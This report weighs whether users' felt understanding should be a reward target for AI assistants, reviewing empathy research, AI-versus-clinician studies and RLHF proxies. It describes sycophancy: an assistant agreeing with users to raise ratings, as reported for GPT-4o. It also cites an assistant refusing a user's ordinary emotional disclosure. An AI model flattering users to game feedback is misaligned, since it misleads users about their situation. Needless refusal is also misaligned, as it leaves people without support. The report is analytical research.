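# Should Users' Feeling of Being Understood Be a Training Target for AI Assistants?

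## What does it mean to feel understood, and what would make it a training target?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Many people now bring them private troubles, and when raters compare written replies to patients, they often judge the AI's replies more empathic than the clinicians'. Developers already train assistants on people's ratings of their replies. They could also train an assistant to make its users feel understood. The feeling would then be a *training target*, a quantity that developers adjust the model to increase rather than only measure.

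Suppose a woman writes to an assistant one evening about a quarrel she had with her sister on the phone that afternoon. She has driven their father to his hospital appointments for five months, but her sister told her she never turns up for the family. The woman shouted something cruel and hung up. Her sister has since sent two messages asking to talk. The woman has not answered them, and she wonders whether to tell her sister to stay away from their father's birthday.

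Suppose the assistant could send either of two replies. In a soothing reply, it writes that after five months of driving such a remark would hurt anyone, that her anger makes complete sense, and that she has every right to keep the day free of people who don't value her. In a probing reply, it also acknowledges the five months and the hurt, but then asks whether the sister knows about the appointments and mentions that two messages in one evening look like an attempt to make up. The soothing reply makes the woman feel that someone finally understands her, while the probing reply stings a little. But she is more ashamed than angry and would miss her sister badly, and the probing reply makes a phone call the next morning much more likely.

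### Feeling understood, being understood and being better off

*Felt understanding* is a person's own report that the other party grasped their situation and feelings. The soothing reply produces more of it. *Accurate understanding* is how correctly the other party understands the person's situation, feelings and needs. The probing reply shows more of this because it fits a woman who wants a way back. *Perceived empathy* is anyone's rating of how empathic a reply or conversation partner seems. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes over time, which researchers track through outcomes such as loneliness, distress, health and relationships.

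People often feel understood by someone who has not understood them. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 people, in which listeners' minds wandered 24% of the time and speakers consistently overestimated how attentive their partners were. Speakers even overestimated the attention of partners who could not hear their words but had an incentive to act as if they could. Attention alone does not ensure understanding, but an inattentive listener can hardly understand much.

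A listener can also understand someone and get no credit for it, and a common cause is disagreement. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, in which the researchers held the listening constant or varied it separately from agreement, and revealed only after the conversation whether the listener agreed with the speaker. Speakers judged the disagreeing listeners to be worse listeners, even after the researchers controlled for how likeable they seemed. The proposed explanation is that people assume their own views are correct, and so infer that anyone who still disagrees can't have listened properly. The woman who feels stung by the probing reply is making much the same inference. An assistant can therefore make users feel understood more easily by agreeing with them. When an assistant affirms a user's views or actions more than the facts or fairness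 to others warrant, researchers call it *sycophancy*, and the soothing reply, with its line about people who don't value her, is already somewhat sycophantic.

Perceived empathy differs from felt understanding because anyone who reads a reply can rate its empathy, while only the recipient can report feeling understood. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) draws on a dataset with both kinds of rating. For the *recipient ratings*, 501 people recorded an account of a complex personal situation, received a written reply, and rated how heard it made them feel. For the *observer ratings*, 1,449 other people later read the exchanges and guessed how far each reply would make the discloser feel understood, validated and cared for. An observer might like a soothing reply that the recipient would find canned if she had received nearly the same sentences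 last week about her boss.

A reply's effect on the user's welfare can also differ from how much empathy it shows or how understood the user feels. A curt "ring her before work" might mend the quarrel without showing empathy or making the user feel understood. After the soothing reply, the user and the sister might still spend the birthday apart.

A study of an actual assistant offers tentative evidence that feeling understood is only loosely related to being understood accurately or to feeling better. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults used an emotional-support agent for 14 days, with 1,093 sessions in all. In each session, the system estimated the user's emotional state on three scales, and users rated themselves on the same scales without seeing the estimate. After the conversation, they rated how well the agent had understood them. Those ratings averaged 5.45 out of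 7 and bore almost no relation to the size of the system's errors. For errors in estimating how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.17 to 0.15. Users who felt better understood also tended to report more improvement in mood, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for under 2% of the variation.

Three numbers on a scale measure only a small part of accurate understanding, since an agent could get them wrong and still see exactly what the quarrel was about. The study also had no comparison group.

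### The empathy cycle

*The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic exchange into three phases. If the woman is talking to a friend, the first phase is resonation, in which the friend takes in what she says and comes to sense the shame under the anger. The second is expression, in which the friend conveys this in words or actions. Felt understanding belongs to the third and last phase, reception, in which the woman takes in the friend's response and becomes aware that the friend has understood her. What she says next usually shows whether she felt understood, and the cycle starts again.

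Each step can fail while the others go well. The friend may sense the shame but say nothing, or may name it gently and the woman may still hear a reproach. Barrett-Lennard called this "slippage" and expected measures from different phases to agree moderately at best. The evidence he reviewed in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993) fits this expectation. Outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated weakly with the clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. Therapists' ratings of themselves matched the clients' ratings little better. He did not think bad questionnaires could explain the pattern, since the ones used were reliable.

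Barrett-Lennard's theory offers some support for training on the feeling of being understood, because he expected reception to be more directly linked to outcomes than the earlier phases. Understanding that never reaches the other person can't do much for them. But he was writing about the reception of empathy that the listener actually had. In his view, a listener who repeats the speaker's words back with an air of concern is not expressing empathy at all, and he suspected that outcomes might be better when the phases matched. So the theory gives no reason to expect the same benefit when the feeling of being understood comes from something other than actual empathy, and training on reception alone does not directly train the earlier phases.

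Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), most of the 21 people interviewed thought that chatbots don't resonate or care as people do, but still credited chatbots with in-depth understanding.

### How psychologists measure the feeling

Barrett-Lennard also built the best-known questionnaire. As Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Development and validation of a 12-item version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory*, respondents think of one particular person and judge statements such as "___ nearly always knows exactly what I mean" and "___ usually senses or realizes what I am feeling". Answers run from −3 (strongly untrue) to +3 (strongly true), with no neutral zero. The questionnaire has parallel forms for the person being understood, the person trying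 to understand them and an observer.

Relationship researchers, notably Harry Reis, study perceived partner responsiveness, a concept slightly broader than feeling understood. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) defines it as how much someone who has disclosed something believes that their partner showed understanding, validation and caring. The scale in Crasta, Rogge and colleagues' *PRI Handout* (2025) has eight positive statements, such as "really got my point of view", and eight negative ones, such as "dismissed my concerns too easily", each rated from 0 to 5. Researchers score the positive and negative statements separately and can set the time frame, from the last two weeks down to a single interaction. An AI company would need the developers' written permission to use the scale commercially.

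The feeling heard scale in *Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) is probably the closest fit to a chat with an assistant, because it concerns one conversation. Its eight statements include "I felt heard by the other(s)", "the other tried to put him/herself in my shoes" and "we understood each other". In a Dutch survey of 194 people, the first of these accounted for 56% of the variation in the whole scale, so a single question captures a fair amount of what the scale measures. Roos and colleagues also dropped the statement "we looked at things differently", because answers to it correlated only weakly with the rest. This is mildly encouraging for the probing reply, since it suggests that people can differ with someone and still feel heard.

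These questionnaires don't test whether the listener understood the speaker correctly. An answer to "Knows exactly what I mean" records only what the speaker believes about the listener. The answers also overlap with how much the speaker likes the listener. When 362 people, mostly describing spouses and partners, filled in the short version of Barrett-Lennard's inventory, the empathy items shared roughly four fifths of their reliable variation with the items on affection, sincerity and acceptance, based on figures from Chen and colleagues. An assistant could therefore raise its score through *warmth* (a caring, friendly and validating manner, whatever the content of the reply) without understanding users any better.

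### From a rating to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way of training on human judgements, which has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then show people pairs of replies to the same message, record which reply each person prefers, and use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*. This model takes in a message and a reply and outputs a score, the *reward*. Developers train it to score the preferred reply in each pair above the other. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

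To use this method to train for felt understanding, a developer would replace "which reply is better?" with "how understood did you feel?" and train the reward model to predict the answers. The predictions would be rough. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected users' own ratings of an assistant's empathy in 695 conversations. A language model asked to predict these ratings on a five-level scale chose the right level 49% of the time. The reward would then be an estimate of how understood users say they feel, and the developer would be hoping that feeling understood is correlated with users' welfare.

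A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Lambert calls the reward in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective". The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the law in its chapter on human feedback.

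A toy calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of how well the reply grasps the situation and how much it agrees with the user, and that both vary across replies independently and in the same way. On average, half of the top-rated replies' lead then comes from grasp and half from agreement. The rating is still a useful guide, but only half of a higher score reflects better grasp. The problem is worse if agreement does harm, as it does when the woman is deciding whether to shut out her sister, and worse still if grasp is harder to improve than agreement. Then a little training improves grasp somewhat, but a lot of training mostly increases agreement, so the rating keeps rising while the replies become less helpful.

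Something like this has happened with OpenAI's widely used model GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model partly on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the company conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that in one update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Four roles the feeling could have

How much of this danger applies depends on how a developer uses the measurement. The boldest choice is to maximise felt understanding. The reward then depends only on the predicted feeling, so every increase in that feeling is rewarded, and a soothing reply always scores higher than a probing one.

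Felt understanding could instead be one term among several in the reward. OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as combining reward signals from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a mixture from the empathy cycle. A language model scores resonation, expression and reception, and a penalty discourages flattery and padding. Under a mixture, the probing reply can score highest if the other terms favour it strongly enough. But if felt understanding has a large enough weight, it is in effect the quantity being maximised.

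A third possibility is to set a minimum. A reply that leaves the woman feeling dismissed loses reward, but above some threshold, making her feel more understood earns nothing, and other aims decide between the replies that pass. If the probing reply passes, the soothing reply no longer gains an advantage from making her feel better understood. Quan and colleagues used a similar threshold outside training. When a user rated the agent's understanding at 4 or below out of 7, the system prompted the user for a correction.

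Finally, developers could measure the feeling without training on it, as Suh and colleagues did. They would ask users how understood they felt and study the answers, but keep them out of the reward. Keeping to measurement alone is harder than it sounds. If a company trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one whose users feel most understood, it has still selected for the feeling, as training on a reward would, but in fewer and coarser steps.

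## Do people rate AI replies as more empathic than clinicians' replies?

When people read single written replies to patients without knowing who wrote them, they usually rate the AI's replies as more empathic than clinicians'. The gap is very large in some studies and close to zero in others, and in dermatology raters found the clinicians more empathic. Almost all of these ratings come from observers. There is less evidence on how people rate an assistant they have just talked to, and it is less favorable to the AI.

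### The Reddit study

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions drawn at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. A physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked answered each question in October 2022. That December, the researchers put each question to the newly released ChatGPT in a fresh session. For each question, three members of a five-person team of health professionals read the question and both replies, in random order and with giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They picked the better reply and scored each one for the quality of its information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic).

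The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. Based on average scores, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies were rated empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The chatbot's replies were also longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the signs that call for a doctor, and said only in its last paragraph that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave the chatbot's reply 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33. Nobody asked the person which reply they preferred, and someone frightened might well have wanted the answer in the first line.

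Another person had run into a metal bar and hit their head. The physician sent only a list of warning signs, which the raters scored slightly higher for quality than the chatbot's longer reply (4.67 against 4.33). They scored the physician's reply lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three raters preferred the chatbot's reply overall.

The physicians in this study were volunteers typing short answers to strangers on a public forum, so the result is weak evidence of how they talk to their own patients. All five raters were co-authors of the paper. They were not told which replies came from ChatGPT, but they could probably often guess, because its replies were four times as long and had a recognisable style.

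### Pooling the studies

The meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies available by late 2024. The studies compared AI replies to real patients' questions with replies from clinicians or other healthcare staff. The AI replies scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them. The other two studies both concerned dermatology.

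The studies used different scales, so Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a *standardised mean difference*, the gap between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. Across the 13 studies they could pool, the average difference was 0.87 in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.20. They equate this difference to roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

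They also gave the result as a 73% chance that an AI reply would seem more empathic than a human one. This figure follows if the ratings of AI replies and of human replies both form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI curve sits 0.87 higher. For one randomly chosen reply of each kind, the AI's rating minus the human's is then 0.87 on average. The standard deviation of this difference is √2, or about 1.41, because the variances of the two ratings add up. The AI reply is rated higher whenever the difference is above zero, and zero is 0.87 / √2 ≈ 0.615 standard deviations below the average. About 73% of a bell curve lies above that point. If AI and human replies were rated equally on average, the figure would be 50%. On a real five-point scale many pairs would tie, so the 73% is an idealisation.

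The average also doesn't show how much the studies differed. I-squared, the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The table lists the 13 pooled results and applies the same conversion to each. The second row is the study by Ayers and colleagues.

| Patients' questions | Human writers | Raters | Standardised mean difference | Chance that the AI reply rates higher |
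|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about care | Patient relations officers | Laypeople, health professionals | 2.08 | 93% |
| General health, Reddit | Physicians | Health professionals | 1.91 | 91% |
| General health, German website | Specialist physicians | Patients, health professionals | 1.44 | 85% |
| Laboratory results | Physicians | Health professionals | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | Patients, surgeons | 1.42 | 84% |
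| Mental health | Mental health professionals | Psychology student, trainee psychologist | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other providers | Medical students | 0.83 | 72% |
| Autism | Physicians | Health professionals | 0.80 | 71% |
| Hospital reception desk | Nurses | Laypeople, health professionals | 0.79 | 71% |
| Internal medicine | Physicians, nurses, other staff | Health professionals | 0.48 | 63% |
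| Lupus | Rheumatologists | Patients, rheumatologists | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | Patients | 0.15 | 54% |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | Laypeople, health professionals | −0.99 | 24% |

The interval from 0.54 to 1.20 describes the uncertainty about the average, and the next study could easily fall outside it. The nine studies of GPT-4 averaged 1.03, but their results differed so much that a tenth study of the same kind could fall anywhere from about zero to about 2.1.

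Howcroft and colleagues are inconsistent about the last row of the table, a dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues. They list it among the studies they left out of the pooling, but elsewhere they say it made the result for GPT-3.5 non-significant. They seem to have pooled it, because a plain average of all 13 rows is 0.89, close to the reported 0.87, while the average without that study is 1.05.

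The four studies of GPT-3.5, the older model, averaged 0.51, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), so we can't conclude from it that better models seem more empathic.

### What the raters were judging

Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question the researchers wrote themselves. Howick, one of the review's authors, states in a popular article, *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025), that the raters used "validated assessment tools", but this is true of only one study.

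Many of the questions used to compare AI replies with clinicians' replies measure warmth at least as much as understanding. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, and asked GPT-4 to reply as if it were a physician. The patients who rated the replies gave GPT-4's an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the specialists' 2.70. But they were asked "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", and a reply can be friendly without showing any understanding of the patient's situation. Other studies asked how compassionate, "humane" or emotionally connected the replies were.

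The exception was the multiple sclerosis study by Maida and colleagues, in which 1,133 patients rated replies on the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, which runs from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists, a statistically clear but tiny difference. A better questionnaire might shrink the gap because it covers more than tone. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the Maida study also differed from the others in its patients, neurologists and questions, and it tested replies to only four questions.

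Raters from different groups can also disagree about the same replies. In the lupus study, rheumatologists rated GPT-4's Chinese replies as significantly more empathic than their colleagues' replies, while patients saw no clear difference. For the English replies, patients strongly favoured GPT-4 but rheumatologists did not.

None of the 15 studies had the person who asked the question rate the reply. Some raters were patients, but they judged replies to other people. In the reception-desk study, an AI system supervised by nurses spoke with real outpatients through a synthetic voice, but the empathy ratings came from people who read the transcripts afterwards. The studies therefore measured empathy as outsiders perceive it, which is a poor guide to felt understanding, as Barrett-Lennard found in psychotherapy.

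### Who the AI was up against

In most of the studies, the human writers were answering strangers, often on public forums. Only two of the 15 had clinicians answering their own patients, with access to their records. Both results, 0.48 in the internal medicine study and −0.99 in the dermatology study, are below the pooled average. A doctor who knows the patient can mention last month's test or a treatment that didn't work, which ChatGPT could not have known about. But two studies are too few to establish whether knowing the patient explains the lower results. In the internal medicine study, raters also decided first whether a reply was usable and could then tick empathy as one of the reasons, rather than scoring it on a scale.

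The other dermatology study compared dermatologists with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, in live chats. The researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion. The dermatologists used more of these phrases in total, but the AI used more phrases of compassion. The researchers noted that nobody had instructed the AI to use empathic language. The models in the review's other studies weren't instructed to either, so those results may understate how empathic the models' replies could be when asked.

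*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model with clinicians who were trying harder. The researchers wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, each with five questions from the patient or family. Intensive care physicians with more than ten years' experience answered the questions and were told to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 also answered them, with a prompt that asked for empathy. Other physicians revised GPT-5 drafts to produce a third set of replies. Then 15 physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare rated all 45 replies without knowing how each was produced.

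| Median empathy rating (1 to 5) | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | Physician revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| People outside healthcare | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

In the main analysis, GPT-5 alone did no better than the physicians alone. In a secondary analysis, raters from outside healthcare scored GPT-5's replies 0.22 points higher than the physicians'. This gap is far smaller than the tenfold difference on Reddit, which suggests that much of the Reddit gap came from the circumstances in which the physicians were writing. GPT-5's replies were also the shortest of the three kinds this time. However, the language was Japanese, the patients were fictional and the subject was death, so the two studies differ in much more than the physicians' effort.

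The success of the revised drafts is hard to interpret. These replies had been through two rounds of writing, and the study did not include replies in which one physician revised another's draft for comparison. Different physicians wrote the two sets of human replies, and the researchers did not analyse what the revisers changed. The raters also agreed with each other only weakly, reaching 0.28 for empathy on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement.

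*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a live deployment in which GPT-4 drafted 9,621 replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and tone was one of the things that discouraged them from using more.

### Newer reviews and newer models

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies from 2023 to early 2025 and pooled four of them, finding an average difference of 1.02 in the AI's favour (0.44 to 1.60). This result is not fully independent of Howcroft and colleagues' review, which already included six of the ten studies. The figure is also doubtful because the methods section lists the Reddit study among the four, while the results section replaces it with a study by Yan and colleagues that found almost no difference.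 Based on Howcroft and colleagues' figures for the overlapping studies, the four would average about 1.08 with the Reddit study and about 0.6 with the Yan study, so the reported 1.02 fits the first set much better.

The Yan study is worth more attention than the pooled figure. On questions about inflammatory bowel disease, raters gave ChatGPT 3.98 out of 5 for empathy and gastroenterologists 3.95. But ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from back-and-forth consultations between patients and doctors. Chatbots may be best suited to giving a single reply to a single message. In the Reddit study, as Quartz noted, the chatbot never had to follow up or tell a patient something unwelcome.

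Richter and colleagues also note that, in the study by Armbruster and colleagues, patients gave high ratings to the few GPT-4 replies that physicians had marked as potentially harmful. The human specialists had given more harmful advice than GPT-4. But the patients couldn't recognize the potential harm, which is a bad sign for any training method that relies on their impressions.

All the models in Howcroft and colleagues' review date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have kept their lead, at least on the original kind of test. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares replies from GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies from Reddit users who identified as physicians. Assessors judged the replies on ten qualities, including empathy. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings than the AI models' replies on every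 quality except the use of references. Gemini did better than GPT-5 on empathy, so results for one AI model may not hold for another.

Trials with real patients have begun, but they don't always measure the AI's own empathy. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports a randomised trial that analysed 2,069 participants at two Chinese medical centres. Before seeing a specialist, some of them spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report for the doctor. Patients and carers who used PreA without help from staff later rated the ease of communicating with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 for those who had not used it. They also found the doctor more attentive, even though the consultation was more than a minute shorter. These ratings favour using the AI, but patients and carers were rating a human doctor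 who had received PreA's report, not PreA itself.

### When people rate their own conversations

In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate partners from their own conversations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read a news article, wrote about it, and then discussed it online with either another worker or a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The chatbot had instructions to act like a highly empathetic person. Afterwards, the participants answered the question "do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 155 conversations, the human partners averaged 5.42 and the chatbots 4.04.

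The participants also answered more specific questions. The chatbots fell furthest behind on sharing the participant's emotions (1.62 against 2.37, on a scale from 0 to 4) and came closer on seeing the participant's point of view (2.33 against 2.66). Participants felt equally close to both kinds of partner and rated the conversations with chatbots as better overall, so they were evidently not just giving the chatbots lower ratings on everything.

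This reverses the usual result, but we can't attribute the reversal to the change from observers to recipients, because too much else changed as well. The human partners were fellow crowd workers rather than clinicians, and the topic was a news story rather than a personal problem. The instructions limited the chatbot to two sentences at a time. Its messages were labeled "Bot:", and the word "genuine" is likely to make people ask whether a machine can have empathy at all. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested such labels directly by varying who raters believed had written the replies from the Reddit study.

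Liu and colleagues also ran two analyses that bear on whether the difference lay in the words. A statistical model that estimated empathy from word use alone found no difference between the humans and the chatbots. GPT-4o, which read the conversations without labels, rated the chatbots lower than the humans (4.10 against 4.98). But it correctly guessed which partners were chatbots 61% of the time, and its ratings barely correlated with those of the people in the conversations (0.07). An outside reader can evidently agree with the participants on average and still barely predict how any one of them felt.

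Some evidence suggests that recipients can also prefer AI replies. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment in online emotional-support chats in which users rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones until they learned that an AI had been involved. So the AI's advantage probably doesn't disappear just because the raters are the recipients. A cleaner test would have people write about their own trouble, receive one human and one AI reply of similar length, and rate both before learning who wrote them. Observers would then rate the same pairs.

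Suh and colleagues' SENSE-7 dataset contains users' ratings of their own conversations with AI, but it has no human partners for comparison. The 109 participants, all employees of a large technology company, discussed their own problems with one of four AI agents, usually for about ten turns. After each conversation they rated every reply and then the whole exchange. The average rating was "good" or "very good" in 604 of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise and analyse further. So Liu and colleagues' result does not mean that people generally find chatbots unempathic.

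However, when a conversation contained even one reply that the user rated "poor" or "very poor", the user's overall empathy rating was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. The raw difference was also large, at 1.14 times the spread of the ratings. One participant, worried about making progress on several projects at once, told the agent that its list of seven suggestions was overwhelming. The agent apologised and sent three more. The participant called the empathy "superficial" and wrote that a person who had answered this way would have made them feel invalidated. Another participant told the agent about the guilt of suing their sister, and it replied that it was unable to help and recommended a professional or someone they trusted.

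An observer might have missed some of these failures. Suh and colleagues found that users often judged replies by expectations they had never stated, which makes the ratings hard to predict from the transcript. For example, a list of tips for someone who feels low can look considerate to anyone who doesn't know that the person wanted to talk first.

It is less certain that the poor reply caused the low overall rating. Users rated the individual replies only after the conversation ended, so someone who left annoyed may have marked down a reply that hadn't bothered them at the time. Conversations with a poor reply were also about two turns longer on average, which gave them more chances to go wrong. But if one bad reply can outweigh nine good ones, scoring replies one at a time, as Ayers and colleagues did and ordinary reward models do, will overestimate how empathic the whole conversation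 seems to the user.

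## Why do AI replies score higher, and does it matter who people think wrote them?

AI replies score higher mainly because of how they are worded. Part of the advantage comes from comparing AI with people who are often short of time, but AI replies keep a smaller lead over some people who wrote at length. It also matters who people think wrote a reply, because they usually rate the same words as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote them. When people can choose who replies to them, they pick a human somewhat more often than an AI, even though they rate the AI's replies higher.

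### Separating the text from its author

Ruben and colleagues took 65 of the 195 questions in the Reddit study, along with the physicians' and ChatGPT's replies. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly chose whether the reply came from a physician or ChatGPT, and also which of the two they named as its author. They recruited 2,484 people online and analysed the ratings of the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered the named author.

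| Mean empathy rating (1 to 5) | Named author: physician | Named author: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The columns show the effect of the text. With the same named author, the chatbot's text scored 1.07 or 0.97 points higher than the physician's, or 1.02 on average. The rows show the effect of the name. The same text scored 0.35 or 0.25 points higher when participants thought a physician had written it, or 0.30 on average. Ruben and colleagues found no interaction between the two, so a physician's name helped both kinds of text by about the same amount. With correct labels, the chatbot's text scored 0.72 points higher than the physician's (3.30 versus 2.58), which equals the average text effect minus the average name effect (1.02 − 0.30).

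The sizes of the differences are less certain than the pattern. The paper gives the chatbot's replies an overall mean of 3.25, which is lower than both of the means it should combine, so the two analyses probably used different sets of replies. Only 476 of the 1,454 participants had read that a chatbot was the author. If that group is small because more of its members forgot the label, those who remained may have paid it unusual attention, which would exaggerate its effect.

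The named author affected more than the empathy ratings. Participants rated the quality of information in the same chatbot-written text 4.19 when they thought a physician had written it and 3.94 when they thought a chatbot had. Their ratings of trust, liking and overall goodness were also higher when they thought the author was a physician.

### What the chatbot's replies contained

Eleven research assistants, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the replies on 13 features from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The table shows nine of them. Cohen's d here is the average gap between the scores of the two replies to the same question, divided by the spread of those gaps, so it isn't directly comparable with the pooled difference of 0.87 in the previous section.

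| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
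| Impression of being hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The largest difference by far was that the physicians seemed to be in a hurry. The chatbot also validated feelings more, with lines such as "It is understandable that you are feeling anxious", and included more medical information, so its replies differed in content as well as tone.

A reply can sound attentive and still miss what is troubling the patient. One 28-year-old on the forum had a possible narrowing of the aorta and had read that people who don't get treatment as infants live to 35 on average. The physician, who wrote an unusually long reply, explained that the figure applies to people who never get treated, and added "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT's reply called the anxiety understandable, explained what the aorta does and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but never mentioned the life expectancy figure.

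Ruben and colleagues also found that validation, reassurance, active listening and similar features, as a group, predicted higher empathy ratings for both the physicians' and the chatbot's replies, as did seeming unhurried. The coded features explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's. One likely reason is that hardly any of the chatbot's replies seemed hurried, so hurriedness could explain little of the variation in their ratings.

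### Unlimited time against scarce time

The impression of hurry suggests that these studies may partly reflect a difference in how much time the writers had. The Reddit physicians were volunteers who wrote briefly, while a chatbot can write at length to everyone who asks. If time were the whole explanation, the AI's lead should disappear when the human writers also write at length.

Length alone can't explain why AI replies scored higher in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, with no word limit. Three AI models answered the same posts, with instructions to keep to 150 words. The humans averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and well above Llama 3.1 (147) and Qwen 2.5 (166). Raters found all three models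 more empathic than the humans, by between 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations, and the two models with shorter replies did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

This gap is much smaller than the 1.91 in the original Reddit study, and close to the average of 0.54 that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite from a review of 19 comparisons. The raters and topics also differed, so the drop from 1.91 is only a rough guide to the effect of time. But it fits Kokita and colleagues' finding that experienced physicians who were trying to be empathetic matched GPT-5. Lack of time probably explains much of the Reddit gap, but some of the AI's lead remains when humans write longer replies.

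What remains seems to come from a formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the sentences and phrases in each reply into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure. Most of the AI replies followed the same order:

1. They open by paraphrasing the person's situation and validating the feelings, often after a line such as "I'm really sorry to hear that".
2. They move on to advice and information, with more paraphrasing to tie it to the person's case.
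3. They return to validation or encouragement, and may go round again.

The full version of this template matched between 83% and 90% of each model's replies, but 40% of the freelancers'. The researchers had built the template on those same replies, so they tested it on three newer models and 1,000 new posts. It matched between 60% and 83% of the new AI replies and 6% of replies from ordinary Reddit users. In one exchange, a person wrote that a video game was driving them to rage and self-harm. The AI replied that it was "understandable to feel passionate about something you enjoy", listed six numbered strategies, and closed with a reminder that their well-being mattered more than any game.

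The formula works well in a study where each rater reads a few replies. A user who brings an assistant a new trouble every week will see the pattern repeat, and Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test whether users come to like it less. The formula also leaves out questions, the tactic most likely to improve accurate understanding. In the first set of replies, no model asked a question more than 11% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 did so about 1% of the time. However well an assistant paraphrases what the woman wrote, it has to guess whether her sister knows about the hospital trips unless it asks.

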